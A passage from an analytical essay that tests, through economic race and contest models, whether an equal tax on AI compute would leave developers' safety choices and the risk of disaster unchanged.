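| 0.10 | 3 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1.00 | 0% |

The developers that stay in the race become more careful because they have fewer rivals, not because of the fee itself. The last row is the extreme case, in which a developer with no rivals has no reason to take any risk.

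Lower enmity makes exit more likely, because a developer outside the race still benefits if a rival succeeds. At e = 0.5, the fifth developer would do slightly better outside the race even without a fee, with an expected payoff of 0.25 instead of 0.24. The model's assumed number of developers may therefore not hold once developers can choose whether to race.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager make the same point about their own model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023). The model has fixed budgets and a fixed set of racers, but they note that if states had to pay for capability and safety, some might do best to stay out of the race, as most states have done with nuclear weapons.

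However, having fewer developers can also make disaster more likely. When developers know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, but they are less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from five developers to two reduces the probability of disaster from 72 percent to 56 percent. With μ = 6, the same change raises it from 0.5 percent to 2.1 percent.

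A fee that removes only the weakest developers can do much better, because they would have taken the most risks. In the earlier example with e = 1 and μ = 1, two developers know only their own capability. Suppose each must decide whether to pay a fee of 0.2 without seeing the other's choice. In the simplest equilibrium, a developer with a capability below 0.2 stays out. A developer at exactly 0.2 wins only if its rival stays out, which has a probability of 0.2. It can be completely safe in that case, so its expected gain from racing equals the fee. Stronger developers also take more precautions than they would without the fee, because they may have no rival to beat. A developer with a capability of 0.6 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.6. The probability of disaster falls from 67 percent to 34 percent, and there is a 4 percent chance that nobody builds the AI.

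These figures depend on the tax being large compared with the prize. If winning is worth hundreds of times the tax, a developer with a reasonable chance of winning safely has little reason to leave the race.

### When luck also helps decide the winner

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the developer with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between two states in which the leader is more likely to win but not certain to. Each state's capability is again a random number between 0 and μ, and its performance, like the score in the earlier model, is its capability minus its safety. A state that is ahead by d in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows without limit the race approaches the two-developer version of Armstrong and colleagues'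 model.

The early atomic bomb project illustrates low decisiveness. Estimates made in 1939–1940 of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. Scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission.

A flat fee and equal subtraction leave safety choices unchanged here too, because the chance of winning depends on the difference in performance. Equal division again shrinks μ. When neither state knows any capability, the equilibrium formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues derive simplifies to

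s = mμ²/[4e × ln cosh(mμ/2)]

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine and s again cannot exceed 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, a 50 percent tax under equal division has these effects on the probability of disaster:

| Decisiveness m | No tax | Taxed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 31% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 58% |
| No limit (Armstrong and colleagues) | 50% | 67% |

Luck weakens the effect, because a small cut in precautions no longer guarantees winning a close race. Under the formula, safety also never falls below 2/(em), however heavy the tax. This minimum is 0.4 when m = 5 and e = 1. If m is 2 or less, both states are completely safe at any tax rate.

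The direction of the effect seems robust. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the paper, reports that risk never rises with μ, whatever the states know about each other, so equal division never makes such a race safer. It also reports that μ matters more when decisiveness is high, and suggests that decisiveness is likely to be high if progress comes mainly from scaling up compute with known algorithms. Compute then accounts for more of the leader's advantage, so the tax probably does the most harm in the races it is best able to slow.

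The tax might also change decisiveness. If it led developers to look for new algorithms instead of buying more chips, the outcome of the race would become less predictable. In the table's example, lowering m from 10 to 5 while the tax shrinks μ would leave the probability of disaster at 45 percent, close to the 42 percent without a tax. Nobody knows how large such a shift would be.

Which version of the tax fits the model depends on what capabilities represent. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat them as the result of attributes such as a country's GDP and military spending. A compute tax would reduce only the part that depends on AI chips, so its effect would be well below that of the full equal division in the table. They justify holding capabilities fixed by arguing that such races are too short for states to expand their military budgets much. This is plausible for states but less so for AI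 companies. Epoch AI's estimate that training costs grow 3.5x a year implies that a company can change its position within months, so the fixed-capability results apply at most to a short final stage of a race between companies.

### When knowledge grows during the race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a longer race. Two states start with some knowledge of a dangerous technology, on a scale from 1 to 3. In each period, a state can launch the most powerful version it can build, launch a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 moves up a level with fixed probability α. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can use it without danger. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster costs both states 1.

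None of the three forms of the tax fits this race exactly, because each state reaches its capability level by chance over time. Since compute speeds up research, the most natural way to include an equal tax is to lower α for both states. One can test this with the numbers Stafford and colleagues use for a race with low enmity. Both states have reached level 2, e is 0.3 and α is 25 percent. The weaker version succeeds 45 percent of the time, causes a disaster 5 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing. The powerful version does nothing only 5 percent of the time, and its probability of disaster can vary.

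If a 50 percent tax reduces α by a third, to 16.7 percent, the states' choices usually stay the same. When the powerful version causes a disaster more than 21.3 percent of the time, both states launch the weaker one with or without the tax. When the powerful version causes a disaster less than 21.0 percent of the time, both launch it either way. Between those values, the tax changes the outcome. At 21.2 percent, for example, the safest equilibrium without the tax is for both to launch the weaker version, and the total probability of disaster is 8.7 percent. With the tax, each state would rather launch the powerful version, and the total probability rises to 22 percent.

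The states become more reckless because the tax delays the moment when one of them reaches level 3 and ends the race safely. The longer that takes, the more launches by its rival each state faces, and the more attractive it is to try to win immediately. The delay adds a little danger even when the choices do not change. If both states launch the weaker version, the tax raises the probability of disaster from 8.7 percent to 9.1 percent, because they make more launches before either masters the technology. If the tax slowed launches as much as research, so that every period lasted 1.5 times as long, neither the choices nor the probability of disaster would change.

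A flat fee also changes safety choices here if states pay it in every period, because a state can stop paying by ending the race. In the same example with e at 0.15 and no fee, both states wait until one of them reaches level 3, and there is no risk of disaster. A fee of 0.02 per period, or 2 percent of the cost of a disaster, is enough to make a state launch the weaker version instead of waiting. If both do so, the probability of disaster rises to 8.7 percent.

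Stafford and colleagues leave out the cost of effort, but they recognise that a state facing very high costs might end the race by launching despite the danger. They expect this to be rare, because states would usually rather invest in other technologies or sources of advantage than bear unsustainable research costs. The example shows that even sustainable costs can prompt a launch when states are already close to launching, but it doesn't show how often they are that close.

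The model also gives a reason to doubt that closer races are always more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' race with public capabilities, a smaller lead always means less safety, so equal division does harm. Stafford and colleagues find the same when enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak, because the laggard then waits until it has caught up. But when enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance, it gambles on launching early. Catching up makes this laggard more careful, because it can then achieve the same performance with less danger. A tax that narrowed the gap would therefore reduce the risk in that race.

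## Testing the claim when developers buy capability to win a fixed prize

When developers buy their capability, an equal compute tax can slow the race without changing anything else. Each developer buys less compute but spends the same amount of money, has the same chance of winning and chooses the same level of safety. The proof is short but needs five conditions. The most doubtful is that the odds of winning depend only on the ratios between developers' compute.

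### Two developers and a prize of 100

Economists use the word contest for any competition in which everyone pays to take part and only one side wins. The most common contest success function gives each contestant a chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. Gordon Tullock made it popular in 1980 with his work on rent-seeking, which means spending money to win a favour such as a monopoly licence. If developer A buys x units of compute and developer B buys y, then

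A's chance of winning = x/(x + y)

A more general version raises x and y to a power μ. According to *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, μ works like decisiveness in the race between two states, in that luck matters less as μ rises.

Suppose the prize is 100, a unit of compute costs 1 and μ is 1. If both developers have bought x units, one more unit raises a developer's chance of winning by 1/(4x), which is worth 100/(4x). Each developer buys until that equals the price, at 25 units. Each wins half the time and expects a profit of 50 − 25 = 25. A 50 percent tax raises the price to 1.5, so each developer buys 16.7 units and again spends 25.

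The same thing happens when the developers start with different costs. If A pays 1 per unit and B pays 2, A buys twice as much compute as B, with or without the tax:

| | Compute bought (A, B) | Spending (A, B) | Chance of winning (A, B) | Profit (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, no tax | 25, 25 | 25, 25 | 1/2, 1/2 | 25, 25 |
| Equal costs, 50% tax | 16.7, 16.7 | 25, 25 | 1/2, 1/2 | 25, 25 |
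| Costs of 1 and 2, no tax | 22.2, 11.1 | 22.2, 22.2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 44.4, 11.1 |
| Costs of 1 and 2, 50% tax | 14.8, 7.4 | 22.2, 22.2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 44.4, 11.1 |

This tax raises revenue without leaving the developers worse off, because they were spending mainly to cancel out each other's spending and both now buy less compute. When their costs are equal, they pay 16.7 in tax between them, and compute sellers receive 16.7 less.

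For the same reason, the tax doesn't drive anyone out of the race. With five equal developers, each spends 16 and expects a profit of 4, whatever the tax rate. A flat fee of 5 would make all five expect a loss, so at least one would leave.

### Adding a safety choice

The developers above choose only how much compute to buy, but testing the neutrality claim requires that they also choose how safe to be. Let s again be the probability that the winner's AI works. Suppose precautions slow a developer, so that x units of compute produce (1 − s)x units of capability. A developer gets 100 if it wins and its AI works, and nothing otherwise.

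If a developer lowers s by a small amount ε, its capability rises by a proportion ε/(1 − s). Its chance of winning rises by a smaller proportion, because it already has part of the total. The increase is ε/(1 − s) multiplied by its rival's chance of winning, q. The probability that its AI works meanwhile falls by a proportion ε/s. The two effects balance when

s = 1/(1 + q)

In an even race q is one half, so both developers choose a safety level s of two-thirds, and the probability of disaster is one-third. Each buys 16.7 units of compute without the tax and 11.1 units with a 50 percent tax. The formula for s doesn't include the price or amount of compute, so the tax can affect safety only by changing q, which stays at one half here.

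With costs of 1 and 2, A wins 63 percent of the time and chooses a safety level of 0.73, while B chooses 0.62. The probability of disaster is 31 percent. These figures are the same at any tax rate. As in the race with fixed capabilities, the weaker developer is less careful.

Making the race more decisive lowers safety, but the tax still doesn't affect it. At μ = 1.5, two equal developers choose a safety of 0.57 instead of 0.67, with or without the tax.

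### The change-of-units argument

These results follow from a general argument that doesn't require solving the race. Suppose developer i pays r per unit before tax, buys x units and chooses safety s. With the tax, its expected payoff is

(prize) × (chance of winning) × s − r(1 + τ)x

Let z = (1 + τ)x for every developer. This is the compute each could have bought with the same money if there were no tax. The cost in the formula becomes rz. The chances of winning are the same whether calculated from x or z, because multiplying every developer's compute by 1 + τ leaves the ratios unchanged. The payoff is therefore the same as in the untaxed race for a developer that buys z units.

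A 50 percent tax has the same effect as making every unit of compute a third smaller at the same price. Each equilibrium of the untaxed race has a counterpart in the taxed race, with the same safety choices and all compute divided by 1 + τ, where τ is the tax rate. The tax adds no other equilibria. This holds for any number of developers, even if their costs or prizes differ, and for equilibria in which developers choose at random between strategies.

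It depends on five conditions. Three are premises of the neutrality claim itself: one tax rate for everyone, a fixed prize, and safety that doesn't depend on the amount of compute. The other two are more specific:

1. *Odds depend only on ratios.* For given safety choices, multiplying everyone's compute by the same number changes nobody's chance of winning.
2. *Costs are proportional to compute, or to the same power of it.* If everyone's cost rises with the square of compute, for example, the argument works with z = x√(1 + τ).

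The usual statement of the neutrality claim omits the condition about costs. It also omits part of the condition about ratios, that precautions must slow a developer by a percentage. Suppose instead that a precaution reduces capability by a fixed 4 units, perhaps because the developer has to withhold a feature, and raises the probability that the AI works from 80 to 90 percent. In an even race for a prize of 100, this precaution is worth about 5 to a developer. Replacing the lost capability costs 4 without the tax and 6 with it, so both developers take the precaution in the untaxed race and neither does in the taxed one. They would still take a precaution under the tax if it reduced capability by 15 percent instead of a fixed amount.

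### What happens when a condition fails

Two of the five conditions concern what the developers are racing for. If the prize shrinks while the developers are delayed, z units in the untaxed race and x units in the taxed race no longer win the same prize. If safety depends on the amount of compute, those z and x units no longer give the same protection.

The tax changes the odds when any of the other conditions fails. The examples below apply a 50 percent tax to the race with a safety choice. Without the tax, the race in every row is even, both developers choose a safety level of 0.67, and the probability of disaster is 33.3 percent.

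| What differs | Chance of winning (A, B) | Safety (A, B) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50%, 50% | 0.67, 0.67 | 33.3% |
| B's costs rise with the square of its compute | 46%, 54% | 0.65, 0.68 | 33.2% |
| A already owns 15 units, which escape the tax | 55%, 45% | 0.69, 0.64 | 33.0% |
| Only A pays the tax | 42%, 58% | 0.63, 0.70 | 32.7% |

In the second row, B cuts back less than A because each unit it gives up would have been expensive. In the third row, A would have bought only 1.7 more units without the tax. With the tax it buys none, because it already owns more than it would buy at the higher price. B still has to buy all its compute at that price.

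The developer that gains from the tax becomes more careful and the other becomes less careful, so the probability of disaster barely changes. It falls slightly in every row because the tax makes the odds less even, and disaster is most likely in this race when the odds are even. A tax that made an uneven race more even would raise the probability of disaster.

A race that may end without a winner also breaks the condition about ratios. Jia and colleagues describe contest success functions with a constant in the denominator, such as x/(x + y + 10), where the constant allows for a draw. With this function, a 50 percent tax in the race without a safety choice raises the chance that neither developer wins from 17 to 24 percent, because the tax reduces x and y but not the 10.

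### Odds that depend on the gap in compute

The main counterexample to the claim is a race in which the odds depend on the gap between the developers' compute, which an equal tax narrows. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed this formula as an alternative to Tullock's. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the same formula to performance, with m in place of k:

A's chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp[k(y − x)])

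In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04, and the prize is worth 400 to A and 100 to B. A spends 65.8 and B spends nothing, because no amount of spending would pay for itself. A wins with a probability of 93.3 percent. Adding a 50 percent tax to the example gives these results:

| | No tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Compute bought by A | 65.8 | 53.6 |
| A's spending | 65.8 | 80.5 |
| A's chance of winning | 93.3% | 89.5% |
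| A's expected profit | 307.4 | 277.6 |
| B's expected profit | 6.7 | 10.5 |

B gains from the tax although it buys no compute. A loses and has more reason to cut precautions, because one unit of capability now adds 0.375 percentage points to its chance of winning, up from 0.25 before the tax. A precaution that reduces A's capability by a tenth now costs it about 8 in money, up from about 6.6. A would therefore drop some precautions that it would have taken without the tax, including some that slow it by a percentage.

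The tax can also stop a race of this kind altogether. Hirshleifer shows that two equal sides can both spend nothing in equilibrium if the prize is worth no more than 4/k to each, which is 100 when k is 0.04. A 50 percent tax raises that limit to 150. Two developers competing for a prize of 140 would race without the tax but buy nothing with it. In Tullock's contest the tax can't do this, because if neither side spent anything, either could win for certain by spending a tiny amount.

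In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun extend the difference-formula model to any number of contestants, who may value the prize differently. They find that at most one contestant is active unless luck plays only a small part. Heavy compute spending by several rivals is therefore weak evidence for the difference formula, although the formula allows it if luck plays a small enough part.

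### Which formula fits an AI race

Economists have derived both formulas from general principles, so neither is merely a convenience. *Contest Success Functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives them from properties that a contest might have, the most important being that the outcome between two contestants doesn't depend on what a third one does. Tullock's formula also requires that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the odds unchanged, and Hirshleifer's requires that adding the same amount to everyone's effort does so. *New contest success functions* (2014) derives a family of formulas that mixes these last two properties and includes both formulas as special cases.

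Tullock's formula therefore already assumes the condition about ratios, so a modeller who adds an equal tax to it and finds the same odds has learned nothing about AI races. The evidence has to come from the reasons for thinking that an AI race follows the formula.

The best reason comes from patent research, where Jia and colleagues report a proof by Baye and Hoppe that a patent race can be equivalent to Tullock's contest. In such a race, each firm's research spending sets its chance of making the discovery at any given moment, and the first firm to succeed wins a fixed prize. The equivalence requires constant or diminishing returns to research, a prize that is not too large, and firms that hardly discount the future. If they do discount it, the discount rate appears as a constant in the denominator, like the 10 in the example of a draw, and the tax is no longer neutral.

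Baye and Hoppe also model an innovation tournament, in which the firm with the best design wins. Each firm pays for a number of independent research trials, and its chance of winning equals its share of all trials. In the equivalent Tullock contest, the prize usually grows with the total number of trials, because more trials produce a better winning design. A tax that reduced the number of trials would then also reduce the prize.

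Hirshleifer, who was thinking mainly of war, expected the ratio formula to apply on an open battlefield where both sides are well informed. He expected the difference formula to apply where the weaker side has refuges and the stronger side gets tired or distracted. Loyal customers or a specialised market are something like refuges for AI companies and might let a developer survive with little compute, but they protect a share of today's sales more than a chance of reaching the decisive technology first.

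A difference formula can also give the same odds as a ratio formula, depending on what it subtracts. Hirshleifer's formula turns into Tullock's when capability rises with the logarithm of compute. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) describes a family of difference formulas that can also give the same odds when everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number. Putting numbers into a model is therefore a safer test of neutrality than looking for a minus sign. A 25 percent tax passes the test if two developers with 100 and 60 units of compute have the same odds as two with 80 and 48, at the same levels of safety.

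### Lessons from taxes and caps on lobbying

The closest thing to a formal debate about the neutrality claim is a dispute among economists over limits on political lobbying. They model lobbying as an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays its bid. Tullock's contest approaches this auction as μ becomes very large. None of the papers discusses AI, but an AI race would have the same structure if the developer with the most compute always won.

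In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale show that a strict spending limit can increase total spending. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to the stronger lobbyist and 60 to the weaker one. Without a limit, they spend a total of 48 on average, and the stronger one wins 70 percent of the time. If neither may spend more than 28, both spend 28, for a total of 56, and each wins half the time. The weaker lobbyist competes harder because the stronger one can no longer outspend it. Che and Gale point out that limits on research spending could likewise raise total spending and bring an innovation sooner.

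This matters for AI because many proposals for slowing its development are limits. An equal cap on compute differs from a strict equal tax because it binds the strongest developer first. That can make the race closer, and a cap in a certain range could even make it faster.

Kaplan and Wettstein, in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, replied that real limits are rarely strict. US baseball and basketball teams, for example, can exceed their league's salary limit if they pay a luxury tax on the excess. They therefore treat a cap as a rise in the cost of bidding that is equal for both bidders, and prove that it changes neither the bidders' expected spending nor their chances of winning. With prizes of 100 and 60, the lobbyists still spend 30 and 18 on average, and the stronger one still wins 70 percent of the time. The bids fall because part of the money now goes on fines or less efficient ways of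 competing. Under a 50 percent compute tax, the same two bidders would buy 20 and 12 units on average instead of 30 and 18.

The result is more general than the change-of-units argument in that the cost increase need not be proportional. As long as both bidders face the same costs, the highest bidder wins however those costs rise. A progressive compute tax, with a higher rate on larger purchases, would therefore be neutral in this race but not, in general, in Tullock's.

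Che and Gale (2006) accepted the result in a reply and explained it simply. One can think of each lobbyist as choosing a cost to bear rather than a bid. Whoever chooses the higher cost makes the higher bid, with or without the cap, so the relationship between costs and bids doesn't matter. This is the change-of-units argument for an all-pay auction.

They also considered a case where one lobbyist can raise money more easily than the other. A fine still has no effect, because it raises the amount of money needed for a given bid equally for both. But a penalty that adds the same burden to both lobbyists' costs, such as a risk of prison, increases expected total costs. The added burden is larger relative to the stronger lobbyist's low costs, so it narrows the gap between them and makes them compete harder.

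In one example, developers A and B compete for a prize of 100. A pays 1 per unit of compute and B pays 2, and the developer with more compute always wins.

| | Cost per unit (A, B) | Expected total spending | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 1, 2 | 50 | 75% |
| 50% tax | 1.5, 3 | 50 | 75% |
| Charge of 0.5 per unit | 1.5, 2.5 | 60 | 70% |

If developers pay different prices, a fixed charge per chip or per unit of computing therefore favours the one with the higher costs. In the Tullock race with a safety choice, the same charge lowers A's safety from 0.73 to 0.71 and raises B's from 0.62 to 0.63. The probability of disaster rises from 31.4 to 32.3 percent because the race becomes closer.

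The neutrality of fines also depends on an impartial judge. *Caps on political contributions, monetary penalties and politician preferences* (2009) finds that if the politician cares which policy wins, a cap with fines is never neutral, for either the expected cost of contributions or the resulting policy. A similar problem arises in an AI race if something other than compute favours one developer and the tax doesn't reduce that advantage. For example, a government that preferred a domestic company might give it a contract unless a foreign rival were far ahead. An equal tax would shrink the rival's lead in compute but leave the government's preference unchanged.

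### What a laboratory test would look for

An inexpensive experiment could test the change-of-units argument. Two groups could play the contest for a prize of 100, with one paying 1 per unit and the other paying 1.5. If the argument describes how people behave, the second group will buy a third fewer units and spend the same amount of money as the first. Adding a safety choice to the game would test the neutrality claim itself.

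The prediction can hold even if the players don't find the equilibrium. If people in both groups spent 40 percent more than the equilibrium amount, the tax would still change neither their total spending nor their odds of winning. But the prediction does depend on players deciding how much money to spend rather than how many units to buy. A player who had decided to buy 25 units and stuck to that number would spend 37.5 after the tax instead of 25.

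Developers might do the same if they planned training runs of a certain size and then looked for the money. If both developers kept to their plans, the tax would cause no delay, and they would earn less. If A kept to its 25 units while B adjusted to the higher price, B would buy 15.8 units, and A's chance of winning would rise from 50 to 61 percent.

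## Testing the claim when safety work also needs the taxed compute

When safety work runs on the same chips as capability work, an equal compute tax reduces both, and developers can end up safer, less safe or as safe as before. The outcome depends on whether scarcer compute reduces the protection that safety work provides faster than it reduces the capability that makes protection necessary. The change-of-units argument for races in which developers buy capability does not cover this case, because it requires that safety not depend on the amount of compute.

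### A race in which safety uses compute

Jensen and colleagues model developers who buy compute at a price r per unit and divide it between safety and performance, their word for capability. A developer that puts Xₚ units into performance and Xₛ units into safety gets

p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents β and α measure the returns to compute. With an exponent of 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its result. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. At θ = 0 performance makes no difference, while at θ = 1 a system that performs twice as well gets half the safety from the same safety compute. θ can also be negative if only safe products perform well in the market. Jensen and colleagues give the example of autonomous vehicles, which few people would buy if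 they were unsafe.

The odds that a developer causes no disaster are s, so the probability that it causes none is s/(1 + s). An s of 4, for example, means an 80 percent chance of no disaster. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in a Tullock contest.

In one version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, so two developers that are each 80 percent safe avoid disaster with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the probability of avoiding one is 80 percent.

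The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, and the losers get 0. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer also loses an amount d. All developers pay for their compute whatever happens, so buying more of it for safety costs money and also slows a developer down.

Jensen and colleagues assume that compute is the only input developers buy, partly because it is central to deep learning and partly because developers can adjust their stock of chips to a new price more easily than their research staff. This leaves out the possibility that a tax would lead developers to replace chips with people, which would matter if people could replace chips more easily in safety work than in capability work.

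### Why scarcer compute can raise safety

Suppose a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by the same factor c. Its performance rises by a factor of c^β, and its extra safety compute multiplies s by c^α. But the higher performance also makes the system harder to protect, which multiplies s by c^(−θβ). The combined effect is

s(cXₛ, cXₚ) = c^(α − θβ) × s(Xₛ, Xₚ)

More compute for both safety and performance makes the system safer if α > θβ and less safe if α < θβ, because performance then grows faster than protection. A tax reduces compute, so it has the opposite effect. This gives Jensen and colleagues' Claim 1, that when developers are identical, a higher compute price raises the probability of a safe outcome if and only if θ > α/β.

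One sentence in the paper's introduction states this condition in reverse, but the scaling formula and the worked example support the version in Claim 1. Jensen's later summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains the condition in terms of budgets. If safety research needs a larger share of compute as capabilities grow, more expensive compute is likely to improve safety.

For example, let α = β = 0.5 and s = 4. If a developer keeps its spending and its split between safety and performance the same, a 50 percent tax cuts both uses of compute by a third.

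| θ | s after the tax | Each developer's chance of causing no disaster | Two developers, either can cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.27 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.59 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.64 → 0.64 |
| 2 | 4.90 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.64 → 0.69 |

At θ = 0, the developer loses protection and gains nothing. At θ = 2, its system is also 18 percent less capable, and the gain from lower capability exceeds the loss of protection.

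The boundary moves if safety work needs less compute. In the extreme case, where α is 0 and the amount of compute makes no difference to safety work, the tax raises safety whenever θ is above 0. Premise 4 of the neutrality claim, that safety doesn't depend on the amount of compute, therefore needs both α and θ to be 0. Even if safety researchers need no chips, a tax that holds back capability makes their job easier.

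### The ratio at which the tax is exactly neutral

The change-of-units argument gives a more precise result than Claim 1. Let zₛ = (1 + τ)Xₛ and zₚ = (1 + τ)Xₚ, the compute that the same money would have bought without the tax. Performance is then B(1 + τ)^(−β)·zₚ^β. If β is the same for all developers, the tax reduces everyone's performance by the same percentage and leaves the odds of winning alone. Safety becomes

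s = A(1 + τ)^(θβ − α)·zₛ^α·(B·zₚ^β)^(−θ)

The taxed race is therefore the untaxed race with A multiplied by (1 + τ)^(θβ − α), so an equal tax has the same effect as a change in the productivity of safety work. With α = β = 0.5, a 50 percent tax is equivalent to an 18 percent fall in that productivity at θ = 0 and a 22 percent rise at θ = 2.

At θ = α/β the multiplier is 1, so the tax changes only the amount of compute. This holds for both versions of the disaster risk, and even if developers differ in A, B or their losses from a disaster.

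In the earlier example, a developer has 100 units of compute and uses a fifth of it for safety. A 25 percent tax cuts the safety compute from 20 units to 16. With α = β = 0.5, those 16 units do 89 percent of the work that 20 did, but the system's performance also falls to 89 percent. At θ = 1, a system with 89 percent of the performance needs 89 percent of the safety work, so in this model 16 units are exactly enough.

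The condition about β matters because developers with different returns to compute lose different amounts of performance under the same tax. Suppose two developers with equal odds of winning have β = 0.6 and β = 0.4. If both keep the same spending and the same split between safety and performance work, a 50 percent tax reduces the first developer's performance by 22 percent and the second's by 15 percent. The first developer's chance of winning falls from 50 to 48 percent.

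### How developers change their split

The 0.77 and 0.83 in the table hold the split between safety and performance fixed, but the tax gives developers a reason to change it. Jensen and colleagues found their equilibria by computer. For two identical developers, however, the conditions for an equilibrium are simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster, which costs developers only the prize (d = 0). Let the prize be 100, and let σ be the chance that a developer's own system is safe. In equilibrium each developer spends

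on safety: 100 × ασ(1 − σ)/2

on performance: 100 × βσ[1 − 2θ(1 − σ)]/4

The first formula contains 1 − σ because extra safety is worth most when much risk remains. The second contains θ because performance also makes the developer's own system more dangerous, which is a reason to spend less on it. With σ = 0.8 and α = β = 0.5, each developer spends 4 on safety, and spends 10 on performance at θ = 0, 6 at θ = 1 and 2 at θ = 2.

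Solving these formulas together with the equation for s gives the full effect of a 50 percent tax:

| θ | Chance that the winner causes no disaster: no tax | Taxed, split fixed | Taxed, split adjusts | Share of compute for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% | 29% → 31% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 40% → 40% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 83.0% | 80.7% | 67% → 63% |

Developers respond to the tax by changing how they split compute between safety and performance, which partly offsets the tax's effect on risk. At θ = 0, the tax leaves more risk to remove, so they shift compute towards safety and recover about a quarter of the loss. At θ = 2, the tax leaves less risk, so they shift compute towards performance and give up about three-quarters of the gain. Assuming a fixed split can therefore greatly overstate the tax's benefit.

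The share of compute that developers give to safety, shown in the last column, can be a misleading measure of caution. At θ = 0, the share rises after the tax, but systems become less safe. At θ = 2, the share falls, but systems become safer.

Claim 1 can also be supported by hand using these formulas. If θ ≥ 0 and α ≤ 1, the formulas have only one solution for σ, and σ rises with the compute price exactly when θ > α/β.

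### When one developer pays less than the rest

Jensen and colleagues also let developers pay different prices for compute, as they would if an equal tax had exemptions or rebates. They find that a low enough price for a single developer can bring the probability of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to 1, provided that developers lose more than the prize in a disaster. Rivals become practically unable to compete, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap compute for safety.

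Smaller price cuts for one developer can reduce safety. In one example, unless θ is quite low, safety first falls as that developer's compute price drops, then rises towards 1. While the rivals are still close enough to compete, cheaper compute has the same effect as in Claim 1.

Which developer to favour depends partly on who can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers, one twice as productive at performance, and give one or the other compute at half price. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is better for safety whenever θ is above −1. If either developer can cause one, helping the more productive developer is better only when θ is high enough. At low θ, this help widens the gap, and the weaker developer, which can still cause a disaster, cuts its precautions. At high θ, giving neither developer a discount is best.

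Helping the more cautious developer can also backfire. Suppose two developers disagree about how difficult safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the disagreement is large, helping the one that thinks safety is harder is better for safety, because its rival thinks safety is trivially easy. But if they disagree only a little, it may be better to help the rival, because the cautious developer is less willing to cut its precautions to catch up when it is behind.

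### Limits of the model

Jensen and colleagues didn't find a general formula for the equilibria, so they used a solver. It starts with a guess at each developer's purchases, finds each one's best reply to the others, and repeats this until the purchases stop changing. The final purchases are a Nash equilibrium, though the solver may never finish.

The paper tests each claim at a finite number of parameter values, concentrating on those judged most likely, and accepts the claim if it holds at all of them. It therefore describes the claims as robust observations rather than mathematical results. The choice of test points matters less for Claim 1 than for the claims about unequal prices, because the neutral point and the case of two identical developers can be worked out directly.

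The other limits affect what the model can represent:

- Developers choose once and at the same time, so nobody can react to a rival's progress or use a delay to learn more about safety.
- Nobody can enter or leave the race, so the model can't show a tax driving out weak developers.
- Only relative performance matters to a developer. If developers also value having advanced AI sooner, Jensen and colleagues warn that the claim about helping a single developer no longer strictly holds.
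- A unit of compute serves either safety or performance, never both.

The last assumption is doubtful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that legitimate safety research can also advance capability. When it does, a developer that moves compute from performance to safety loses less speed than the model implies, and the tax has less effect on its odds of winning regardless of how it splits its compute.

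### Evidence on how safety work responds to compute

Whether an equal tax helps or harms in this model depends on α, β and θ, and the evidence is much better for β than for the other two. Jensen and colleagues base their formula for performance on experiments in which neural network performance follows a power law in compute. They say there is far less research on safety, and cite Askell and colleagues (2021) and Bai and colleagues (2022), in which safety follows a power law on some benchmarks. Bai and colleagues also found that harmless models improve with size at about the same rate as helpful ones. Jensen and colleagues point out that size is correlated with compute but is not the same thing.

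If harmlessness and helpfulness did scale alike, α and β would be similar and the boundary would be near θ = 1. But we can infer little about θ itself from this evidence, because a benchmark of harmful answers measures how well a model behaves in conversation, whereas θ is how much harder it becomes to prevent a disaster as systems become more powerful.

The returns to safety compute in the newer models are assumptions rather than measurements. Gan (November 2026) assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety at its normal pace needs no dedicated compute, such as lessons from studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and quadrupling it does so by half. Gan also assumes square-root returns for capability research, so the similarity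 between the two is not evidence that α equals β.

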